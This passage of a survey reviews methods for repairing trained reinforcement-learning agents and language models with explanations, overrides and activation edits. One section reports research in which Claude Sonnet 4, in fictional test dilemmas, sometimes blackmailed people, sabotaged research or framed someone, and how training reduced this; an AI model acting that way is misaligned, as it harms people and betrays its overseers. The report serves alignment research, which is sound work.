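The ordinary starting states may be essential. An earlier version of the method, which restarted training only from critical states, lowered the driving agent's score from 10.30 to 7.62 and made a network-defence agent worse. That version also lacked an exploration bonus, so the comparison doesn't prove that leaving out the ordinary starting states caused the decline.

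A more detailed experiment separates the two. It used an agent that alters malicious programs until a detector no longer recognizes them, so that developers can test the detector. The original agent succeeded 33.8% of the time. After training only from critical states, it succeeded 50.8% of the time when tests also began there, but only 36.2% of the time from ordinary starts. It had learned to handle the critical states but often failed to apply this from the beginning of a task. From ordinary starts, plain further training gave a success rate of 38.8%. Mixing the starting states raised this to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%.

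### How much the explanation contributed

Any extra training might improve an agent, so a higher score doesn't show that the explanation helped. RICE's control keeps the whole procedure, including the mixture and the bonus, but replaces each critical state with a random state that the agent has visited. Cheng and colleagues call this a random explanation, and it serves as a no-explanation baseline. The last column below is the difference in score between explained and random states, divided by the total gain.

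| Task | Before | Plain further training | Random states | Explained states | Share of gain from choosing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3559 | 3639 | 3649 | 3664 | 14% |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3769 | 3966 | 3970 | 3983 | 6% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 14% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2024 | 2133 | 2132 | 2139 | 6% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 | 67% |
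| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 | over 100% |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 79% |
| Altering malware (% success) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 58% |

The explanation contributed little in the four simulated robots, where nearly any further training would have worked about as well. Hopper gained about 104 points with explained states and about 90 with random ones. The difference of roughly 15 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either result (21 with explained states and 39 with random ones), so it could be due to chance.

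The results for the other four tasks are much better. In driving, random states raised the score by 1.42 points and explained states by 6.73, a difference of about three standard deviations. By this comparison, the explanation accounts for 79% of the driving gain. But plain further training did better than random restarts, reaching a score of 13.37, and compared with that the explanation accounts for just over half of the gain. This second estimate is rather uncertain because plain training varied a lot between runs.

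Neither comparison accounts for the time spent producing the explanation. Training the driving agent's mask took almost 25 hours. Cheng and colleagues do not report adding those hours to plain further training, which might have closed some of the gap. I still consider the driving and network defence results good evidence that a post-hoc explanation can improve a repair, because the researchers changed only the choice of states and the scores changed substantially.

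The paper also gives a theoretical limit on how far the refined policy can fall short of the best possible one. This limit grows with the largest value of *d*\*(*s*)/*d̂*(*s*), where *d*\* is how often an optimal policy visits a state and *d̂* is how often the explained restarts cover it. Under the paper's assumptions, this largest value is no higher when training restarts from explained states than from random ones. But the result compares worst cases, so it doesn't guarantee that explained states will give a better policy.

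### The need for a simulator and a correct reward

The argument also assumes that the original agent already reaches the states a good agent would visit. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with *Mountain Car*, where a weak car must get up a hill, the agent rarely left the area around its starting point, so the mask could not identify any useful states. RICE then did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

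The method also needs a way to return to a chosen state. A simulator can reload a saved position, but no one can put a real car back into the same traffic half a second before a crash. The researchers reply that developers usually train agents in simulators anyway. That is fair, but the repair may then fail where the simulator differs from the real world.

A more serious limitation is that both the mask and the further training depend on the programmed reward being correct. RICE is suited to competence errors, but it has no direct way to correct a shortcut or a wrong reward. In *Kangaroo*, where punching monkeys earns more than rescuing the joey, the mask would probably mark the punches as critical, and further training would make the agent better at punching.

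A shortcut survives for a similar reason. In *Pong*, StateMask marked the moments when the ball approached the agent's paddle. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle also has to be in the right place at those moments, so StateMask would probably mark them for this agent too. Restarting from them would give it more practice in a game where following the opponent still works. Retraining with the opponent hidden removes the cue, but someone must first know that the agent relies on it.

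An explanation can still help a person find a flaw in the reward. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the malware agent often compressed a program several times in a row. The agent received a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first compression as important. This discrepancy, along with the poor results of plain further training, led them to inspect the reward. They found that it compared the detector's current score with its score at the start, so a useless repetition received the same credit as the step that had helped.

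The researchers changed the reward to compare each state with the one before it and tripled the intermediate rewards. A new agent trained with this reward succeeded 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%. With the old reward, RICE's automatic procedure had reached 57.5% in the main comparison and 68.2% in the more detailed experiment. Fixing the reward by hand therefore gave the highest success rate, but only by 3.8 percentage points over RICE's better result. This was a single case with two changes made at once, and no control group tried to find the flaw without the mask.

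### Letting a person edit the explanation

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let users correct an agent by editing its explanation. Their agent plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* A user who sees it run into an enemy can pause the game, go back to the moment before and ask why it didn't jump. The program then shows a fixed-format sentence that gives two features of the situation, the chosen action, how safe that action is and the goal it serves.

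The program builds this sentence from the agent's own model of the game. To choose the two features, it collects states whose expected reward is within 5% of the current state's and picks the features most common among them. To identify the goal, it simulates the next two seconds and checks which part of the reward grows most. If the user asked about a specific alternative, the program compares the outcomes and looks for a change in the situation that would have made the agent choose that alternative.

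The user then changes the sentence with drop-down menus, for example from "run right" to "jump right" and from "make progress" to "kill an enemy". The program turns the edited sentence into a patch:

1. It creates a small training level that matches the features in the sentence.
2. The agent begins with the suggested action. After that it mostly follows its old policy, but acts randomly 20% of the time, and more often after each failure.
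3. Only the user's goal earns a reward. Practice normally ends once the agent has achieved it three times.
4. The program computes a new policy from this experience and copies it into the old policy wherever the chosen features apply.

This takes between 5 and 30 seconds. Unlike RICE, it can correct a wrong reward, since the user's goal temporarily replaces the old one.

Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning tried to fix three errors that stopped the agent from finishing a level. They took about 25 minutes on average, and 12 got the agent to the end. Only eight managed to make every change they wanted. The limited set of features and goals, which the researchers had designed by hand, restricted some participants.

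For comparison, the researchers trained eight new agents with traditional reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to steer learning. Finding a policy took three to seven hours. Two agents still made all three errors, and the other six made only one, running into enemies when coins were overhead. The interactive method was faster and fixed more errors.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the users also had the editing menus and a very fast training method. The study needed another group with the same menus but no answers to their questions. All the participants had played *Super Mario Bros.* before, so they could probably see that running into an enemy was a mistake. The explanations may have helped mainly by showing which features the agent could tell apart. When asked about the comparisons with other actions, users most often said it helped to learn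 what would have to change for the agent to take the action they suggested.

The study also provides little evidence about off-target damage, because its main test was whether the agent finished one level. A patch applies wherever its features match, including in places the user never looked at, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that contradictory patches can produce unwanted behaviour. The agent was also unusually easy to patch because it worked from named features, such as the distance to the nearest enemy. An agent that sees only pixels would not give users a list of named features to choose from.

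An explanation can also shape the reward without a user editing it. Liu and Zhu (2025) take up this approach in *Utility*, a paper on using explainable reinforcement learning to improve agents. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) cites that paper. Whether shaping can correct a wrong reward depends on where the added rewards come from. If a program picks them because they raise the original score, the agent may learn faster but will still learn to do what the original reward favours. A person who knows what the agent should be doing can add information that the original reward lacks.

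### Choosing new text for a language model

Language models can learn from ordinary text, so researchers can also use text to supply what training lacks. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem and receives a reward for each correct answer. A model that always makes mistakes at a certain kind of step produces few correct solutions to learn from.

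Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, look for phrases that predict such failures. They collect short phrases from a model's solutions, discard the rare ones and rank the rest by how often solutions containing them are correct. For OLMo2-1B, a small model working on school maths problems, "Let's recheck" was among the lowest-ranked. It appeared in 591 solutions, of which 5.6% were correct. Late in training, about 7% of solutions contained phrases from a larger group of failure phrases. Of these solutions, 24% were correct, compared with 44% of the others.

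Wang and Chen are clear that the phrases do not cause the failures. A model may write "Let's recheck" because it is already confused. But under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of solutions with failure phrases stayed between 5% and 7% even as overall accuracy rose from nearly zero to 47%. For almost half of the affected questions, the same model was correct on another attempt, so it was able to solve them.

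To repair the model, the researchers searched its original training text for passages containing a few of these phrases. They trained an early version of the model on 35 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this text, finished its general training and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings. They trained a control the same way on an equal amount of text from the same source, which they found by searching for neutral phrases such as "step 1". Average accuracy over three runs was 37.4% without extra text, 36.2% with the control text and 38.2% with the targeted text.

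More than half of targeted text's two-point lead over the control came from the control text making the model worse. The gain over doing nothing was only 0.8 points, which Wang and Chen put within the noise. Targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 settings, so choosing text by failure phrases probably has some effect, but most of those comparisons rest on single runs.

It's also doubtful that the repair worked by fixing the diagnosed failures. In one run, the repaired model wrote "Let's recheck" in 2,166 solutions instead of 591, and only 6.3% of them were correct. The success rate after any of the larger group of failure phrases rose from 25.7% to 29.2%, but training on the control text raised it to 28.7%. The researchers therefore don't credit the accuracy gain to fixing the diagnosed failures alone. On a later version of the model, a ready-made collection of maths text, which required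 no diagnosis, worked as well as the targeted text (60.7% against 60.6%).

Training aimed at missing skills looked more promising. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, failed in all 56 solutions containing "the inverse of A". After the extra training, it used the phrase far more often, and about half of those solutions succeeded. But in two other experiments on that model, the average success rate of solutions containing the targeted phrases fell.

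The amount of text mattered a great deal. Before any reinforcement learning, training on 35 million targeted tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight maths and science tests from 37.5% to 40.5%, while training on a billion tokens cut it to 18.8%. The gain from the smaller amount did not last. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained on 35 million tokens scored 43.4%, slightly below the 44.0% that the model without this extra training had reached after 35 steps.

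### Training on the cases that failed

In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. No answer checker could catch this behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they looked for the cause and then for training that would fix it.

They considered three possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They came to favour the third explanation. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools. It seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. They reached this diagnosis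 through experiments with the training data, without any tool for explaining the model's inner workings.

The most direct repair was to train the model on cases like the test. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept the responses in which the model behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then prompted the model to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation when it wrote the examples. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. (These reasons are lessons for the model, so they differ from an explanation of how it makes decisions.)

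Training on cases like the test greatly improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it. In the same way, further training on failed lamps taught the factory cart to look for red paint.

Training worked better with a quite different set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and never has to choose its own action. A model trained on about 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original test as one trained on roughly 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better on the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers did not have a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour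 on the test was 19%.

Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas similar to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero on the test. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

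## Overriding a trained agent while it runs

Retraining changes a network's weights, so it can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. An alternative is to leave the network alone and override it when it is about to make a known mistake. For example, the factory cart could keep its faulty policy while a separate program applies the brakes at certain crossings. The hard part is recognising when to override the network, and an explanation might help.

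### Storing moves that turn a loss into a win

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, look for the steps that decide a game, as StateMask and RICE did later. They record an agent's games and train a second model to predict the result of each game from its record. This model gives every step *t* a value *f*ₜ, which takes account of similar steps in the same game and in other games. The prediction depends on a weighted sum of these values:

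*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₜ*f*ₜ

A large weight means the step matters a lot for the result. The weights are the same for every game, so they identify points in time, such as step 150.

The researchers use these steps to build a patch:

1. They collect games that the agent lost and find the five consecutive steps that mattered most.
2. They replay each game up to that point and take random actions during those five steps. Each lost game gets ten attempts.
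3. If an attempt ends in a win, they store its states and actions in a look-up table.
4. When the agent plays new games, it takes the stored action if the current state is in the table. Otherwise it follows its old policy.

They tested the patch on *Pong* and two games between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in the other, a kicker tries to score against a keeper. With ten attempts per lost game, the agent's winning rate rose by only one to three percentage points. More attempts produced a larger table but not always a better agent:

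| Attempts per lost game | *Pong* | Runner | Kicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |
| 20 | +4.84 | +3.01 | +4.02 |
| 30 | +0.80 | +2.79 | +3.92 |

The *EDGE* supplement explains that a state from a lost game can also occur in a game the agent would have won. The stored action may then turn a win into a loss, and a larger table creates more such cases. Using the table only 14% of the time reduced this damage in *Pong* for tables built with weaker explanations, but also cut EDGE's own gain from 2.75 points to 1.28.

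It's unclear how much of the gain came from EDGE's explanation. Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with four other ways of choosing the steps, but not with choosing them at random. In the runner game, EDGE was clearly better than all four at every table size. In the kicker game, it was clearly better than all four only with 20 attempts per lost game, and in *Pong* it never clearly beat the best alternative.

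According to the supplement, one of the other methods found no winning actions in *Pong*, which left its table empty. Yet the winning rate with this method fell by 1.1 to 2.4 points. If the table was empty, the method did not change the agent, and drops of that size must be noise.

The researchers also tried to train the network on the stored actions instead of keeping them in a table. They report that this "barely works" because the network often forgot what it had learned before. Changing the weights mostly hurt performance, whereas the table improved it slightly.

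A different override worked much better. In the runner game, an opponent can learn to win by falling over in a way that makes the runner fall too. EDGE's explanation of the lost games gave the most weight to the steps where the opponent did this. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, which raised the runner's winning rate by 35 points. Hiding it at steps chosen by the other methods raised the rate by 9 to 25 points. The explanation seems to have made a difference, although the researchers didn't try hiding the opponent at random steps or for the whole game.

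*PolicyGuard* (2026) builds on EDGE's model to defend agents against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave. This defence also works while the agent runs.

### Carrying a rule from one direction to another

Each entry in EDGE's table covers almost exactly one situation, while a rule can cover far more. In the robot games, a state consists of 380 numbers, and two states count as the same only if the differences between them add up to less than 0.0001.

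Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract rules from a trained network, extend them to related situations and enforce them while the agent runs. They call the method LEGIBLE, though the policy itself remains an opaque network. The method is designed for agents whose network estimates the future reward after each action, called the action's Q-value. The agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value.

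The researchers first mine rules from 600 recorded games. LIME, a post-hoc explanation method, makes small changes to a situation and scores each feature by how much it influences the policy's choice. A rule-learning program then builds each rule one condition at a time, giving priority to conditions that involve influential features and that separate the cases where the agent takes an action from those where it doesn't. The rules describe both actions the agent takes and actions it avoids. The researchers keep rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time.

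Next, a person supplies symmetries of the game. *Pac-Man* works the same way in all four directions, so a sensible rule about going north should also hold for going east. One mined rule was:

*avoid going north if the way north is blocked*

The person specifies that a quarter turn changes "go north" into "go east" and "north is blocked" into "east is blocked". The program applies both changes and produces a new rule:

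*avoid going east if the way east is blocked*

Two more turns give the rules for south and west. The network may have learned to avoid walls to the north but not in other directions. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and loses a point for the wasted step.

Suppose there is a wall to the east, and the network's Q-values are 6 for east, 5 for west, 4 for north and 3 for south. Without LEGIBLE, the agent walks into the wall. LEGIBLE sets the value for east to minus infinity, so the agent goes west. If rules recommend exactly one action, LEGIBLE enforces it. If they recommend several, it ignores those recommendations and only blocks the actions that other rules forbid.

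Finally, the researchers test which rules help. They run the agent with each mined rule and its variants as a set, and keep the set if the reward rises by a statistically significant amount. They then combine the successful sets one by one, leaving out any that don't raise the reward further. In two *Pac-Man* levels, a slightly longer version of the wall rule passed this test. For some other directions, the networks had learned versions with extra conditions that limited when the rule applied.

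Tappler and colleagues tested LEGIBLE on six *Pac-Man* levels and five driving tasks, with five trained agents for each. They also trained agents for twice as long without any rules:

| Task | Original reward | Twice the training | With rules | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man*, small | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 | 24% |
| Small, no capsules | 451 | 448 | 636 | 41% |
| *Pac-Man*, medium | 1,340 | 1,371 | 1,601 | 20% |
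| Medium, no capsules | 841 | 789 | 1,050 | 25% |
| *Pac-Man*, full size | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 | 27% |
| Full size, no capsules | 785 | 796 | 1,195 | 52% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 165% |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 303% |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 21% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 10% |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 | 115% |

The paper reports a largest gain of 273%, although the average rewards imply about 303%. The median gain, 27%, is more typical of the method's results. Rules beat extra training in every task, and extra training barely helped in *Pac-Man*.

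To test whether the symmetries mattered, the researchers also tried random rules of similar length that used the same feature values as the mined ones. In *Pac-Man*, at most 4% of the random rule sets raised the reward significantly, compared with 8% to 16% of the sets built from symmetries. But random rules succeeded more often in three driving tasks, including both highway tasks, where the gains were largest. Those gains are therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped. The researchers did not report how much reward a combination of random rules would earn.

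Another useful comparison would be with rules that a person writes without mining the network. Anyone who can specify the symmetries of *Pac-Man* also knows that walking into walls is pointless, so they could have guessed the wall rule. Mining might still reveal weaknesses that nobody would have guessed.

The mined rules also helped diagnose an error that the overrides could not readily fix. Agents trained with another algorithm, PPO, chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. Capsules briefly make ghosts harmless, but the rules mined from these agents rarely checked whether ghosts were harmless. In the small level, the relevant features appeared in 21% of the PPO agents' rules and 60% of the other agents' rules. This plausibly explains the recklessness, but Tappler and colleagues note that guiding an agent with rules does not work well for PPO.

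### Handing over to a safety policy

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) try to help people find and fix unsafe behaviour. They train two models to judge a finished agent's actions, one estimating future reward and the other estimating future penalties for breaking safety rules. A program then groups similar situations and draws the groups as a graph, with arrows for the agent's actions. The graph shows the average of both estimates for each group, so a developer can look for dangerous situations.

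In this repair, a separate safety policy chooses the action whenever the estimated risk of the agent's own choice exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the cart would keep driving if the estimated risk was 0.05, but the safety policy would take over at 0.4. The researchers did not have to retrain the original agent, but they needed a ready-made safety policy.

Researchers tested the override on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They used the graph to find risky situations and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. Attacking the agent in half of these situations cut its safety score by about 72%. Overriding the agent with a safety policy made it much safer under the same attack. The test is mainly evidence that the override protects an agent from someone who interferes with its actions, and weaker evidence that it corrects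 the agent's own mistakes.

A study with 270 participants compared three explanations: reward and risk estimates at single moments, a graph without these estimates, and xSRL's graph with them. Participants predicted what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents without a safety policy, participants answered 60% of questions correctly with either graph and 48% with the estimates alone. For agents with a safety policy, they answered 77% correctly with xSRL's graph, 74% with the plain graph and 69% with the estimates alone.

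Participants also picked the safer of two agents. Averaged over three safety methods, 84% chose correctly with the plain graph, 81% with xSRL, which adds risk estimates to the graph, and 70% with the estimates alone. So adding the estimates to the graph did not help people choose. Participants had also watched videos of the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding, and no group answered without an explanation.

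Shefin and colleagues showed that a risk model trained for an explanation can also trigger a repair, but a developer could train the same model without drawing a graph. Nobody in the study repaired an agent, so the results don't show that seeing the explanation helps someone choose a better fix.

### Editing the software around a language model

To act as an agent, a language model needs additional software, often called a harness, that gives it instructions, carries out its actions and returns the results. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second language model to repair the harness while the first model stays unchanged.

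The second model, which they call the engineer, reads records of tasks that the agent failed. It then writes a patch in code that can intervene at four points:

- before the task starts, to give general guidance
- before each decision, to give a hint
- after the agent proposes an action, to block or replace it before it takes effect
- after the result comes back, to help the agent recover

During training, the engineer writes eight candidate patches for each group of failures. The researchers install each patch separately and rerun the whole group of tasks, including those that the agent had already solved. The engineer's reward is the average change in the agent's score:

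*r* = (1/*n*) · Σ(score with patch − score without patch)

In one group of ten shopping tasks, the average score rose from 0.682 to 0.768, which would give the engineer a reward of 0.086. The engineer therefore learns from whether a patch works, and gets no reward for a convincing diagnosis alone.

The patch in this example prevented the agent from buying things too early by blocking any purchase that was over budget or missing a required option. In one task, the agent had to buy a black-brown hairpiece for less than $40. It found a suitable product but tried to buy it without choosing the colour. The patch blocked the purchase and prompted the agent to choose the colour, and the agent then bought the right hairpiece. Full successes in the group rose from two to five, including both earlier successes. But the patch cannot help if the agent has already chosen the wrong product.

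Shao and colleagues tested the engineer on online shopping, household tasks in a text-based world and database queries. It raised the average success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 44.3% to 53.6%. They also had it write new patches for 20 other models. Of the 63 combinations of model and task, 56 improved, four stayed the same and three got worse by at most two percentage points.

In these tests, the researchers measured improvement on the same tasks whose failures the engineer had seen. In a stricter test, the engineer saw ten failures of each kind, and the researchers applied its patches to 1,270 other tasks. The success rate still rose by 8.9 points, so the patches were not just fixes for individual tasks. Two much larger models not trained as engineers made the agent slightly worse on average in the same test.

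An average improvement can hide damage to behaviour that was already correct. In one group of ten household tasks, a patch fixed six failures but broke the only task the agent had solved. Another engineer, Gemini-3.5-Flash, wrote a patch that reduced successes in a group from seven to zero. The patch forced the agent to put down the first of two objects before collecting the second, overriding correct decisions. The diagnosis was plausible, but the patch's conditions were too broad.

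### Whether an override counts as a correction

After a repair like this, the network still makes its error. The shopping agent still tries to buy the hairpiece too early, and the harness has to stop it. The override therefore corrects the agent only if "the agent" means the whole system that acts in the world, and only where the override detects the error.

In a deployed system, the behaviour matters more than which component produced it. Braking protects a worker standing in front of the cart whether the network or a separate program applies the brakes. The distinction between network and program is also less clear for language models, which cannot act without a harness. Shao and colleagues point out that the same weights can have quite different abilities in different harnesses.

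Overrides also have an advantage for selective repair, because the network chooses exactly as before when their conditions don't apply. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, as shown by the forgetting that Guo and colleagues observed. A developer can also record every intervention and delete a rule that causes trouble. However, reading a rule doesn't reveal all its effects, since a changed action can lead the agent into situations it handles badly. In one household task, the agent got stuck switching between two of the harness's instructions.

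The main weakness of an override is that it may not cover every case. LEGIBLE can recognise every wall in *Pac-Man* because the game supplies a feature that marks blocked directions. A cart that relies on the warning lamp needs an override that recognises barriers, and an override that looks for red paint will miss the yellow barriers in another hall. An override that did recognise every barrier could make the decision by itself, so the network would no longer be needed at crossings.

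The same problem would arise in *Pong* with agents that rely on the opponent's paddle throughout the game. An override would have to track the ball and move the agent's paddle almost all the time, which would make it a second policy. A developer might then prefer to retrain the agent or write an entirely rule-based policy. Overrides are better suited to errors that are rare or easy to recognise, such as buying a product before choosing its colour.

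Overrides can also inherit a flawed reward. EDGE stores actions that win, and LEGIBLE keeps rules that raise the programmed reward. In *Kangaroo*, LEGIBLE could therefore keep a rule that makes the agent punch more monkeys. The method in xSRL can avoid this because it measures safety separately, but only if someone has specified the right safety costs.

Developers can combine an override with retraining. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B directly on successful examples, its average success rate rose to 59.2%, more than the harness alone had achieved. A new engineer trained for this improved agent raised the rate to 64.2%. Retraining may also matter if a developer moves the network to a different harness, where the old error could return.

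## Editing the inside of a trained network

An override stops a network's mistake without removing the cause. If people could find the part of the network that causes the mistake, they could change that part and leave the rest alone. This would be the best answer to the claim that explaining a finished agent only reveals its errors, because the explanation would also show people what to change.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for this approach in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, on the grounds that legible designs often struggle with large and complex systems. Methods that analyse a trained network need no change to its architecture, so they also work on existing networks. One use they propose is editing a policy to remove biases, unwanted associations or dangerous behaviour without retraining it. Their position paper contains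 no experiments, so their argument depends on the results of such edits in other studies.

### Activations and directions

When a network processes an input, each unit outputs a number called its activation. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations change. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector, *h*.

Suppose one layer of the factory cart's network has just two units. A lit lamp adds 3 to the first activation and 1 to the second, while a closed barrier adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second:

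- lamp only: (3, 1)
- barrier only: (1, 3)
- both: (4, 4)

Neither unit represents only the lamp, so switching off the first unit would also remove part of the barrier's signal. But the lamp has its own pattern across the two units, (3, 1). Researchers call such a pattern a direction, and they often call it a feature if it corresponds to something people can recognise.

The simplest edit is activation steering, which adds a multiple of a vector *v* to the activations while the network runs:

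*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*

With *v* = (3, 1) and *α* = −1, the activations for both cues change from (4, 4) to (1, 3), the same as when the lamp is off. But if the lamp is already off, the edit turns (1, 3) into (−2, 2). The network never produced these activations in training, so nobody knows what the cart will do.

Another option is to remove whatever part of the activations lies along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²) · *v*

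For a closed barrier, this gives (−0.8, 2.4) whether the lamp is lit or not, so the lamp no longer matters. But the barrier's signal is 20% weaker, because the lamp and barrier directions overlap. Removing the lamp direction may therefore also make the cart worse at detecting barriers.

### Blinding an agent to one hazard

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) removed directions from an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. Before this edit, the agent failed only about one level in 200.

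The researchers first measured how much each activation in one layer contributed to the agent's estimate of its chances of finishing the level. A program grouped activations that tended to contribute together. The researchers then named each group after the pieces of game pictures that activated it most. One group responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

To test these names, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored one of the directions. If they had named the buzzsaw direction correctly, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

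| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 1,276 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 36 | 469 | 97 | 7 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 3,220 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first edit was very selective. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, from 12 to 97. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can turn round, so the agent may have failed to detect some of these while they were still moving left.

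The edits were more selective than complete. Removing the buzzsaw direction caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. The researchers repeated the procedure but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Similarly, a cart that detects its lamp in two ways would still rely on the lamp after someone removed one of them.

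Hilton and colleagues deliberately made the agent worse with these edits, and they leave open whether editing can also improve an agent. They could explain several of the unedited agent's failures, but removing a direction would not have fixed them. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it steered as if the buzzsaw had gone, and giving it a memory would require a different network.

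### Redirecting the maze agent

A learned shortcut is a better test of repair. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignores it and heads for that corner.

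However, the agent had learned to do more than go to the corner. In about 5,200 mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in CoinRun, where agents collected a misplaced coin more often than if they had ignored it.

A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To check this, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly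 carry the position of the cheese, though not exclusively.

The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze. The agent often went there. In small mazes, the average probability per step that it would move directly towards the chosen spot was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

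Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and they built a similar vector for the top-right corner. They tested both in 100 mazes:

| Edit | Result | Effect on the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Goes for the cheese much less | Worse |
| Add the cheese vector | No change | None |
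| Add the corner vector | Goes for the corner more | Worse |
| Subtract the corner vector | Goes for the corner no less | None |

The two edits that should have repaired the original error did nothing, and the two that had an effect would make it worse. A plausible reason is that the cheese vector encodes where the cheese is, not how strongly the agent prefers it to the corner. Subtracting the vector would then remove the cheese's position, while adding it would only repeat information already in the network.

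The single-activation edit could send the agent to the cheese, but a separate program would first have to find the cheese and mark its position, which amounts to overriding the agent. The edit also works less well far from the route to the corner, where the agent most needs correcting. Mini and colleagues did not repair the agent, but their aim was to understand its goals.

The simple baseline for this kind of error is more varied training. Shah and colleagues placed the coin in CoinRun at random within the last 20% of each level, and the agent trained this way could handle coins anywhere. This required a new training run but no knowledge of the agent's internals, although someone had to realise that the coin's position was the problem.

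Later work on game agents has mostly continued to test whether edits can control an agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adding vectors for planned moves to the activations of an agent that plays *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agent then formed and carried out a longer plan than necessary. This is good evidence that the agent uses those activations to plan, but again the edit made its play worse.

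### Steering the choice itself

Comparing activations in two situations can fail even in a very simple agent. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained an agent to cross a small grid by either of two routes and then tried to make it prefer one of them. The usual method, called contrastive steering, subtracts the average activations on the lower route from those on the upper route. But at the fork, the agent has no memory and receives the same input whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. The resulting vector can only reflect differences from later squares, after the agent has chosen.

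Their own method builds the vector from rewards:

*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) · ∇ log *π*(*a*)

Here *π*(*a*) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ is the change in activations that would raise this probability fastest. *G* is the reward that followed the action while the agent was temporarily rewarded for using the preferred route, and *b* is the reward normally expected. When an action turns out better than expected, the vector therefore shifts to make that action more likely. The researchers add the vector to the activations as in ordinary steering and can remove it at any time.

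| Method | Upper route, when preferred | Lower route, when preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 43% | 57% |
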